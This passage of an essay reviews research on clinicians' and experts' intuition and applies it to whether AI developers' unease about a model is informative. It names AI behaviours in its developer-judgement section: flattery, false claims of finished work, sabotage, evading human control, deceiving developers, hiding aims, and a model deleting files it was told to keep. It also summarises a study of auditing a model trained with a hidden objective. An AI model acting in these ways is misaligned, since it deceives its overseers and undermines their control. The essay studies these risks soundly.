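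Of these children, 30 (1.8%) went into hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 48 (0.7%) of the 6,671 children for whom the clinician had no such feeling. Clinicians had a gut feeling about 38% of the children who later went into hospital and 20% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Children were only slightly more likely to come back to the surgery with worsening symptoms if the clinician had a gut feeling about them (5.0% compared with 4.2%), and that difference could easily be due to chance.

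Even the link between gut feeling and hospital admission nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the other information on the form. They measured the link with an odds ratio, which is the odds of admission when a gut feeling is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no link. Adjustment reduced the ratio from 2.47 to 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). Wheezing and recession (the skin sucking in around the ribs as a child struggles to breathe) accounted for much of the difference. Clinicians were more likely to feel uneasy about children with these signs, and these children were more likely to be admitted whatever the clinician felt.

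Someone who has already seen the formal results needs the adjusted figure. A gut feeling may predict illness well on its own but add no new information if the clinician formed it from signs already in the record. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that some clinicians may overvalue gut feeling, unconsciously using it in place of signs they could assess directly.

The English clinicians may have been answering a different question. They reported a gut feeling for one child in five, so they probably meant something closer to "this child is quite ill" than to unease that the assessment cannot explain. The researchers checked this by looking at the 242 children, about 3%, for whom the clinician reported a gut feeling but rated the illness as mild. That is roughly the Flemish definition, but the odds ratio for admission was only 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13. The Flemish table gives an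 odds ratio of about 38.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the outcomes also differed. Few of the English admissions were for pneumonia, and many were for bronchiolitis, croup or wheezing set off by a virus. Gut feeling may identify dangerous infections better than it predicts ordinary hospital admissions. Treatment may also have hidden part of the link, since 82% of the English children about whom the clinician had a gut feeling received antibiotics, against 26% of the rest. The researchers doubt that this explains much, because two other studies had found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections. The added value of a doctor's gut feeling about a sick child is probably well below a likelihood ratio of 25, but no one has established the exact figure.

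Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. Of these children, 46 had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 (50%) and 19 of the other 116 (16%), a likelihood ratio of 3.1.

Urbane and colleagues describe this result as not significant, but their confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.1, which excludes 1. Their own test also found that gut feelings were far more common among the infected children than chance would explain. They seem to mean that a ratio of 3 is too weak for a doctor to diagnose an infection from the feeling alone. That is fair, but because the base rate was so high, the gut feeling still raised the probability of infection from 28% to 55%.

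The base rate was too high because the sample contained too many sick children. The researchers enrolled only 3.5% of the eligible children who came in during the study period, and families waiting for blood tests or a drip had more time to fill in a questionnaire. The doctors were also meeting most of the children for the first time, so they could not tell whether a child was behaving unusually. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling was right, the child had at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. Like the English doctors, the Riga doctors were mostly uneasy about children whom anyone could have identified as ill with a checklist.

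Fully qualified paediatricians did better than trainees in Riga, with likelihood ratios of 4.9 and 2.4, but the intervals overlap widely.

The Riga study also measured the opposite feeling, a "sense of reassurance" that the child had an illness that would pass by itself. Doctors felt reassured about 46 children, and only two of them (4%) had a serious infection. Of the 120 children who gave the doctor no gut feeling of alarm, 23 (19%) had one. In this small sample, reassurance was therefore much stronger evidence against serious infection than the absence of alarm. Similarly, a manager learns less when testers don't complain about a model than when they say they are comfortable with it.

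### GPs' gut feelings about cancer

Cancer is in some ways a harder test of gut feeling, because months can pass before anyone knows whether the doctor was right. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 European studies. Four of them reported how many patients turned out to have cancer when the GP did or did not have a gut feeling about them. Across these four, the pooled odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the GP had a gut feeling (interval 2.26 to 7.94).

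An odds ratio compares the odds of illness in patients who have a signal with the odds in patients who lack it. A likelihood ratio compares the odds in patients who have the signal with the doctor's starting odds, so it is usually smaller when the signal is informative. Multiplying the starting odds by the odds ratio of 4.24 would therefore overstate the risk. We can calculate the likelihood ratio from the counts that Friedemann Smith and colleagues give for each study.

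| Patients | Cancer when the GP had a gut feeling | Cancer when the GP had none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish general practice | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 4.8 |
| Abdominal symptoms, six European countries | 64 of 1,097 (5.8%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) | 2.9 |
| Norwegian general practice | 58 of 1,515 (3.8%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 2.6 |
| Danish patients referred with serious but vague symptoms | 69 of 287 (24.0%) | 138 of 982 (14.1%) | 1.6 |

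These ratios are modest, but so are those of many symptoms that doctors take seriously. According to the review, the pooled odds ratio is about the same as the one for weight loss in lung cancer (4.3) or for nausea and vomiting in pancreatic cancer (4.5). A GP's gut feeling therefore seems to be roughly as predictive as one such symptom.

Removing the study in the last row of the table raises the pooled odds ratio to 5.43 and leaves no measurable disagreement between the remaining studies. Friedemann Smith and colleagues suggest that its result differs because the researchers meant different things by "gut feeling". It may matter more that a GP had already referred every patient in that study for cancer tests. If all the patients had worried their doctors enough to be referred, an extra gut feeling about some of them would add less information. Developers' unease would also add less if a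 company asked about it only for models that had already failed a test.

The cancer figures are probably somewhat too favourable. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about but only 30.6% of the others. Doctors find more cancer where they look for it, and a slow-growing tumour in a patient they didn't investigate might have remained undetected when the study ended. The review also describes the samples of GPs as highly selected, often with an unbalanced mix of ages and experience.

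In a Dutch study, GPs' gut feelings about cancer were right more often when the GP had more experience, which wasn't the case for the Flemish doctors assessing sick children. When GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, against 26% for less experienced GPs. The more experienced GPs may have sensed cancer better, but they may instead have had older patients or waited for a stronger feeling before referring anyone. We can't tell which from the share of referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis.

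Some GPs in the review left their gut feelings out of referral letters, or chose tests that didn't need a specialist's approval, because specialists had rejected referrals that gave no clinical grounds. Some of the rejected patients later turned out to have cancer. These are anecdotes, and GPs will remember such patients better than the ones the specialist was right to turn away. But an organisation that makes people hide their unease loses the chance to find out how accurate that unease is.

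### Nurses' worry on hospital wards

Nurses see the same patients for hours at a time, and some of the strongest results come from studying their worry. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, studied nurses' worry on four wards of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses gave every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and updated it if their view changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was getting worse, and scores from 2 to 4 indicated increasing worry. The study covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift). The wards returned 93% of the expected forms, so selective reporting is less of a problem than it was in Riga.

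The researchers then looked at who moved to intensive care within 24 hours. The base rate was 0.15% per patient per day. The likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone. (The paper's discussion section attaches the higher figure to scores of 3 and above, but the results and the abstract make clear that it belongs to 4.)

Before the nurse's worry score is considered, the odds that a patient will be transferred to intensive care in the next day are 0.15 to 99.85, or about 1 to 666. A score of 3 or 4 raises the odds to 17.8 to 666, a probability of 2.6%. A score of 4 raises them to 40.4 to 666, or 5.7%. So even among patients with the highest worry score, about 94 in 100 were not transferred in the next day.

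The other 94 weren't necessarily false alarms, because many patients get worse and then recover on the ward. The researchers identified 492 occasions when a nurse gave a score of 3 or 4, or gave a 2 and asked for someone to come to the bedside. Three reviewers then read each patient's record without seeing the score and voted on whether the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. They agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77%. The reliability of worry therefore depends on what counts as being right, since the nurses were right about 3% of the time by one standard and 77% of the time by the other.

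The 77% comes only from occasions when the nurse was worried, so we can't work out a sensitivity or a likelihood ratio for deterioration in general. A patient who deteriorated without worrying a nurse, then recovered without an emergency call, would not appear in the data.

Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). When a senior nurse scored the same patient independently, the two agreed in 93% of cases on whether the patient was getting worse. High agreement is to be expected, though, because both would usually have said no.

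Romero-Brufau and colleagues think the Worry Factor is more accurate than most published early warning scores, which hospitals calculate from readings such as pulse and blood pressure. But they did not test such a score on the same patients. The nurses could also see those readings, and the researchers say they cannot separate intuition from deliberate analysis. The study therefore measures the nurses' overall judgement, and they could have given reasons for some of it. The study took place in one hospital that chooses and trains its nurses carefully, so other hospitals might get poorer results.

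### When worry changes the outcome

Studies like these use worry to predict what will happen to a patient, but worry can also change what happens, because worried nurses call for help. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses whose worry rose to 3 during a shift called a doctor or another senior clinician in 97% of cases, and those whose worry rose to 4 did so in 98%. These calls can distort the studies' results in two opposite ways.

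Worry can cause the outcome it is being used to predict. Somebody has to decide to send a patient to intensive care, and a nurse's worry can influence that decision. The problem is worse for calls to the hospital's rapid response team, which comes to the bedside of patients whose condition is deteriorating. Such a call followed within 24 hours in 63% of cases where the worry score was 4. Hospitals commonly let staff call the team simply because they are worried, so that figure partly measures how often nurses who report worry act on it.

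An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are dangerously ill, and that nurses worry about 10% of patients regardless of health, including 2 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not. Doctors transfer all 20 ill patients to intensive care. They also transfer 10 of the 98 others nurses worried about, as a precaution prompted by that worry. Nurses had therefore worried about 12 of the 30 transferred patients (40%) and 88 of the 970 who were not transferred (9%). A researcher using transfer as the outcome would calculate a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, even though the nurses' worry was unrelated to illness.

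Worry can also lead to treatment that prevents the event, which makes worry look less predictive than it is. Suppose now that the nurses are good and worry about 15 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 others, which gives a true likelihood ratio of 7.5. Doctors respond to the worry and treat 12 of the 15 early enough to keep them out of intensive care. Only eight patients go there, and the nurses had worried about three of them, so the measured ratio drops to 3.4. If the doctors had treated all 15 in time, the nurses would have worried about none of the five patients transferred, and worry would seem to predict that a patient would stay out of intensive care.

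Researchers rarely know which distortion is larger. In the Mayo study, the first distortion seems likely to have inflated the ratios for intensive care. The researchers did not explicitly tell the doctors about the scores, but nurses may have mentioned them when they called. Still, doctors presumably did not move patients to intensive care just to reassure a nurse. Reviewers who judge old records without seeing the score avoid much of the problem, because they can recognise that a patient was in danger even if treatment worked. But the reviewers could still see that somebody had called a doctor.

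The second distortion would affect any AI company that took unease seriously. If testers object to a model and engineers fix the fault before launch, users never encounter it. The objection will then look like a false alarm unless someone records what the engineers found.

### Whether making worry visible saves lives

An accurate signal does not help patients if staff would have noticed the danger anyway or can do nothing about it. To test whether acting on worry helps, researchers can randomly assign some places to act on it and compare deaths there with deaths in the others. A 2025 trial of this kind tested CONCERN, a computer system that uses nurses' record-keeping to estimate how worried they are about each patient.

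In *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain of Clinical Expertise*, Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) point out that nurses write their concerns in many different places in the electronic record, where other staff rarely read them. With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a reading in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. The researchers wanted to find the electronic equivalents of such behaviour and show them to everybody.

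According to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025), the CONCERN early warning system relies mainly on when and how often nurses record things, not on nurses' reports of how they feel. A nurse who checks a patient's breathing every two hours on an ordinary ward, takes vital signs in the middle of the night, or holds back a scheduled medicine is probably worried. The model also uses a small amount of information from the wording of nurses' notes. The whole team sees the result as a green, yellow or red score, updated hourly.

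The trial ran for a year in 74 hospital units in two American health systems. The researchers randomised whole units, so staff in some units saw the scores and staff in the others worked as usual. The first group had 33,024 hospital stays and the second had 27,869. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death was about 36% lower with CONCERN. Patients in that group also went home sooner and had slightly less sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

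Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In the Mayo study, a rise in transfers after nurses worried would have counted as evidence that the nurses were right. In CONCERN, the extra transfers are part of how the system works, so the test is mortality. Units were randomly assigned to see the scores, so neither of the two distortions can explain the difference in mortality.

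This trial is the best evidence that acting on clinicians' worry helps patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* credits the result to making nurses' "expert instincts" visible to the whole team. But the trial only compared units that had a new warning display with units that did not. Without a third group whose display used only pulse and blood pressure, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the nurses' worry and how much from having a prominent warning at all. A fall of more than a third in deaths is also surprisingly large for a coloured score that staff could ignore, and I would want another trial before relying on its size.

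In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who did not co-author the trial, said that charting habits vary between hospitals and between nurses on the same ward, and that a nurse on a hectic shift may enter readings hours late. She added that a relative who fetches the nurse, or a medical student who asks for more information, may also prompt extra checks. Nurses who know what the system looks for might start to chart more often to express worry, which Gleason thought could be a good thing. It could be, but a signal that nurses send deliberately may be less accurate than one they give off without thinking about it.

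Gleason was impressed by the trial overall, but asked whether a patient whom staff rescue early was ever going to need rescuing. Nobody can tell for any one patient, but the death rates across 60,000 patients show that most did not need rescuing and about one in 250 did.

### When the family is worried

Most parents have no medical training, but they know how their child usually behaves. In the Flemish study, a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones was among the strongest predictors of a doctor's gut feeling, with an odds ratio of about 36. The doctors' gut feeling therefore came partly from the parents' worry, so the two are not independent warnings.

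*When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of parents' judgement at a health service in Melbourne. After the first assessment, staff asked the parent or carer, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs. Over 26 months they recorded nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children, and fewer than 5% of the answers expressed worry.

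Of the children whose carers were worried at some point, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the other children. Those with worried carers were also more likely to need a ventilator (1.1% compared with 0.2%) or to die (0.1% compared with 0.02%). After adjustment for other factors, a carer's worry was more strongly linked to intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. In about 19% of cases, the worry came before the first abnormal vital sign, typically by more than seven hours.

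In Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health*, Erin Mills, who led the study, says that children whose carers were worried were around four times more likely to need intensive care. That matches the raw percentages, which don't account for how ill the child already looked. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports that only 24,239 of 73,845 eligible visits had at least one recorded answer about carer concern. If busy staff asked about it mainly when a child seemed ill, the results may not hold for the other two-thirds. Staff also followed the hospital's escalation procedure when a carer was worried, so the worry could have caused some of the transfers that it appeared to predict.

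Parents' concern was much less informative in Riga, where it had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 for serious bacterial infection. The question was probably part of the reason. Researchers counted parents as concerned if they said this illness seemed different from or worse than earlier ones, and about two-thirds of parents in the emergency department said it did. When most parents say yes, their answers can't separate many sick children from healthy ones. In Melbourne, staff asked about change and repeated the question throughout the visit, so a yes was rare enough to be informative.

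England has gone further by giving families a way to act on their worry. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021, after an injury to her pancreas. Her parents had told staff they feared she was getting worse, and a coroner later found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service began to introduce in 2024, patients, families and staff can call at any hour for an urgent review by a team that is not already treating the patient. They don't have to prove that anything is wrong. Hospitals are also supposed to ask patients regularly how they feel they are doing.

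In September 2025, NHS England extended the scheme to every acute hospital in the country and published figures for the ten months to June of that year. Hospitals classed 241 of the 4,906 calls, about one in 20, as leading to a potentially life-saving intervention. These figures show that families use the service and that reviewers sometimes find something urgent. They are much weaker evidence about lives saved than the CONCERN trial, because the hospitals decided which interventions were potentially life-saving and there was no comparison group to show how many of those patients their usual doctors would have treated in time.

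## When expert intuition can be trusted

In the clinical studies, the likelihood ratios for a hunch ranged from less than 2 to about 40. A manager judging a colleague's unease would want to know which end of that range to expect. Some psychologists have studied experts whose quick judgements save lives, while others have counted how often experts do worse than a simple formula. In 2009 a leading researcher from each group published a joint paper on when expert intuition can be trusted, and most of its conclusions apply to people who work with AI models.

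### How a fire commander senses trouble

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed commanders of city fire crews for the US Army to learn how people decide under pressure. He asked commanders with about 20 years' experience about their most difficult fires (Klein, 1995, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*). They had made about 80% of their decisions in less than a minute, and they told him that they never made decisions at all. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports signs that a commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for that type.

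Klein explains expert intuition with the recognition-primed decision model. A commander matches a fire to a pattern learned from earlier ones. The match gives the commander expectations about what the fire will do next, cues to watch, a sensible goal and a usual course of action. The commander imagines carrying out that action, and changes or drops it if it would fail. If the fire then behaves unexpectedly, the commander has to find another explanation. On this model, unease comes from a broken expectation. People can notice that something doesn't fit the pattern before they work out what it is.

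Klein's best-known case, from *Sources of Power*, involves a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but the fire flared up again. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and he hadn't known the house had a basement. According to Police Magazine's *Extra Sensory Policing*, some of his men wondered whether he had extrasensory perception. Klein questioned him and found more ordinary clues. The water had too little effect, the living room was too hot for a kitchen fire, and the fire was strangely quiet because the floor was muffling it.

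The lieutenant's story illustrates the model well but is weak evidence that such feelings are reliable. Nobody counted how often he pulled a crew out of a house and the floor held, and he reconstructed the clues afterwards, so they may not be what caused the feeling. Experts can also explain away a mismatch. Klein looked at 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause, but in some cases the person had all the necessary information and found an innocent explanation for each clue.

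Research on neonatal intensive care nurses offers firmer support for trusting expert intuition. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. By discussing specific cases with them, interviewers identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital then confirmed these cues.

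### How often experts lose to a formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a statistical rule. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes the earliest such comparison they knew of, a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. The rule counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

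Grove and colleagues later gathered 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study as favouring one side if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the expert. (The version published in 2000 has 63, 65 and 8.) The eight had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where experts can safely ignore the rule. The experts' training and experience made little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

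In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information that went into the rule, and more. Extra information helps only if people combine it well, and people are inconsistent. Testers who see an AI model as well as its scores may therefore not judge it more accurately than a rule that uses only the scores. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test profiles, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the statistical models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a model weighs the same facts the same way each time.

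An AI company's evaluations, though, should not count as the statistical rule in this comparison. Grove and Meehl point out that a fixed procedure is not automatically a statistical prediction. The pass mark on a safety test usually comes from somebody's judgement about what score would be worrying, not from a record of which models later caused harm. Such a record would need many similar models and a reliable way to tell which were dangerous, and companies have neither. The research is a good reason to doubt a manager who weighs scores and impressions informally, but it doesn't show that evaluations are more accurate than testers.

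### Broken legs

Meehl allowed one exception. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, we should obviously ignore the formula. Experts often defend overriding a formula by saying that they, too, have noticed something it leaves out.

Grove and Meehl reply that expert and formula are right equally often when they agree, so experts who were usually right when they disagreed with the formula would do better overall, and the studies show that they don't. But they concede that this argument is limited, because many disagreements have nothing to do with special circumstances. Suppose that an expert and a formula disagree on 200 yes-or-no predictions. In 20 of these the expert has noticed a special circumstance, such as a broken leg, and is right 15 times. In the other 180 the expert has just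 weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and is right 80 times. The formula is right 105 times and the expert 95, even though the expert's deliberate overrides were right three times out of four. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised overriding a formula occasionally, but only for a very clear reason.

A broken leg is a clear reason to revise a prediction about someone's plans because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how the injury affects those plans. Unexplained unease has neither advantage, but it can lead someone to evidence that has both. If a tester feels uneasy, looks further and finds the model deleting files it was told to keep, that finding should count against the model no matter how many good scores it has.

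Experts' impressions can also be inputs to a formula. Grove and Meehl see no objection to a rule that uses a clinician's rating or a nurse's description of a patient as "withdrawn". In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a rule combined 30 items, some of them highly subjective impressions of the kind psychiatrists formed every day, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral". The rule predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. An AI company could similarly ask every tester to rate their unease on the same scale before each launch, and set in advance how the ratings will affect the launch decision.

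### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and he expected to disagree with Gary Klein. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two ended up agreeing on most points. They start from Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

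If so, a person can have skilled intuitions only in an environment with regular cues, where what they can observe is stably linked to what happens next. The person also needs enough practice to learn those links, with quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building gives some sign before it collapses. They doubt that public information contains a useful sign of where a share price is going, because traders would already have acted on it. The cues don't have to be certain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they can still learn which bets are favourable.

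These conditions apply to tasks, not to whole professions. James Shanteau's 1992 review listed occupations in which experts perform well, such as livestock judging and chess, and others in which they perform badly, such as stockbroking and personnel selection. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. It is dangerous because neither the experts nor the people who rely on them can easily tell where the skill stops.

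Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. He was working in what Hogarth calls a "wicked" environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to a "kind" one, where it is accurate and plentiful.

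Hogarth and colleagues suggest comparing the cases a person learned from with the cases they now have to judge. Their example is a manager who hires people by their test scores. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have worked, so doesn't know whether low scores predict bad work. If the successful applicants get excellent mentors, they may do well for reasons unrelated to the test. The applicants may also change without the manager noticing, for instance if the local university lowers its admission standards. More years in the job would not correct any of these errors.

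A person's confidence doesn't reveal which kind of environment they learned in. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, even when the evidence is poor. Several weak signs that agree can therefore make someone very sure. Strength of feeling can still be informative, as it was for the Mayo Clinic nurses, whose highest worry scores were also their most predictive. But those nurses saw within hours how their patients did, and a manager shouldn't assume that a very worried developer has learned under similar conditions.

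### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists provide a laboratory example of a signal that experts can use but not explain. Karla Evans, a psychologist now at the University of York, and her colleagues showed mammograms (breast X-rays) to radiologists and novices for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports the results as *d*′, a measure of how well people tell two kinds of image apart, where 0 is guessing. The radiologists scored about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds, while the novices did no better than chance. A radiologist with a *d*′ of 0.7 and no bias towards either answer would call about 64% of abnormal images and 36% of normal images abnormal, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

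In another part of the study, the radiologists saw each image for half a second and then marked the abnormality on a blank outline. They could tell above chance that something was wrong, but they did no better than chance at locating it. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues tested 23 radiologists with older mammograms that had been reported as normal, from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists could sometimes sense an abnormality even in images with no visible sign of it.

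A glimpse can add to a thorough examination, which is the more useful result for a release decision. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) asked 19 radiologists to judge 60 cases, 19 of them cancers, first from a half-second glimpse and later in the usual way. On the scale that Li and colleagues used for evaluation awareness, where guessing gives 0.5, the radiologists averaged 0.77 for glimpses and 0.90 for full readings. Among the cancers, a radiologist's two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), which suggests that the radiologists used different information for each. Multiplying the two ratings improved accuracy by about 3% on average and reduced it for only two radiologists.

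The researchers then combined glimpses with the output of a deep-learning program. On 80 new cases, the program alone scored 0.79, the averaged glimpses of 53 radiologists scored 0.76, and a fixed rule that combined them scored 0.88. This is the arrangement Grove and Meehl had in mind, in which people supply impressions and a rule determines how to use them. The gain is uncertain because the sample is small and the confidence intervals for the program alone and the combination overlap. When each radiologist's glimpses were combined with the program separately, 34 of the 53 radiologists improved its score, including everyone whose glimpses were clearly better than chance.

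The researchers' measures of experience and workload didn't predict which radiologists could judge an image well from a glimpse, though both were related to accuracy in ordinary reading. So a company can't assume that its best analysts also have the most accurate first impressions.

The signal's biggest weakness is noise. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists glimpsed the same images on two occasions. Only 13 of them agreed with themselves at 0.6 or above, the minimum for a usable measure on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. Averaging across radiologists helps, because one person's noise partly cancels another's. The pooled judgments of the 19 radiologists in the first experiment scored 0.85, compared with an individual average of 0.77.

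Cancer was also far more common in these experiments than in real screening, where perhaps six women in 1,000 have it. At that rate, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would raise the probability of cancer from 0.6% to only about 1.1%.

Still, the signal does seem to come from the image. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tested 34 radiologists and found that removing coarse detail could make them better at recognising mammograms taken years before a tumour was visible. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* showed that measurable properties of an image predict radiologists' first impressions of it. People can learn a similar skill quickly if someone tells them the answers. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, after brief practice,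 20 people without medical training could recognise abnormal tissue images in half a second at better than chance.

### Four questions to ask about a developer

Before relying on somebody's unease, a manager can ask whether the danger has regular cues, how many comparable cases the person has seen, how good the feedback was, and how similar the new case is to the old ones. If a developer has used 15 earlier models for daily work and feels that something is wrong with the sixteenth, the answers depend on what the developer is worried about.

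| | Everyday behaviour, such as flattery, careless code or false claims to have finished a task | Rare catastrophic behaviour, such as sabotage or evading human control |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cues | Probably, in the model's wording and work | Unknown, and a model might hide them |
| Comparable cases seen | Thousands of exchanges, but only 15 models | Few or none |
| Feedback | Often within minutes or days | Almost none |
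| Similarity of the new case | Often high, unless training has changed | Impossible to judge without earlier cases |

Developers get fairly good feedback on a model's everyday behaviour. For example, they can check a model's claim to have fixed a bug by running the program. Someone who has done this thousands of times has probably learned what a false claim tends to look like. Their feeling that a new model makes false claims more often than the last one therefore deserves some trust, though they may not be able to distinguish this from a change in tone.

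Judging a whole model is harder. The developer has seen thousands of answers but only 15 models, and may know how only a few of them turned out after launch. If the company withheld a model, the developer never found out whether users would have had trouble with it, much as Hogarth's manager never sees the rejected applicants at work. Changes in training can also make old cues misleading. For example, if a company starts rewarding models for answers that its staff like, the next model may seem trustworthy to those staff whether or not it is.

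Hardly any of the conditions for trusting intuition hold for catastrophic behaviour. A developer who has never worked with a model that was secretly sabotaging its tasks has had no chance to learn what using one feels like. Working with 15 models that seemed safe does little to prepare them to recognise a dangerous one, and if one of the 15 was dangerous without anyone noticing, they have learned to see its behaviour as normal. A developer's lack of unease is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe in this respect.

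The developer's unease may be worth a little more than that, because it combines two judgements, that the model is unusual and that it is dangerous. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a mark of expertise, and someone familiar with 15 models may well have it. But that person has no comparable basis for judging whether the abnormality is dangerous. The lieutenant didn't know what was wrong with his fire, but he had seen enough fires to know he should leave when one didn't respond to water. AI developers don't yet have much experience of which oddities matter.

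Developers' everyday skill would help more if catastrophic behaviour tends to come with small, visible faults. A model that would deceive its developers about something important might also tell small lies about its work, which developers would be well placed to notice. But a model that is good at hiding its aims might be scrupulous about small things. The auditors who are good with accounts are poor at spotting fraud, which is a reason not to assume that developers' skill transfers.

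A company could try to make the environment kinder by giving its testers better feedback. Hogarth and Emre Soyer found that people who usually get probability problems wrong became quite accurate after experiencing many simulated outcomes. Similarly, a company could train some models to have a hidden dangerous tendency, mix them with ordinary ones, and tell testers afterwards which were which. The testers would get feedback they could never safely get from real disasters, and the company could count their hits and false alarms. However, the testers would be learning from planted faults, and would still have to guess how closely faults that arise on their own would resemble them.

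## How accurate AI developers' impressions of their models have been

No AI company appears to have published a count of its staff's hits and false alarms, as medical researchers have for doctors and nurses. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but was the only one that couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data. The experiment tested deliberate investigation rather than informal impressions, and because all four teams studied the same faulty model, it couldn't measure how often people raise false alarms about sound ones.

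The rest of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared developers' beliefs about their own productivity with measurements of it, and have studied how people test models by feel. Enough time has passed to ask whether a few well-known alarms were right.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

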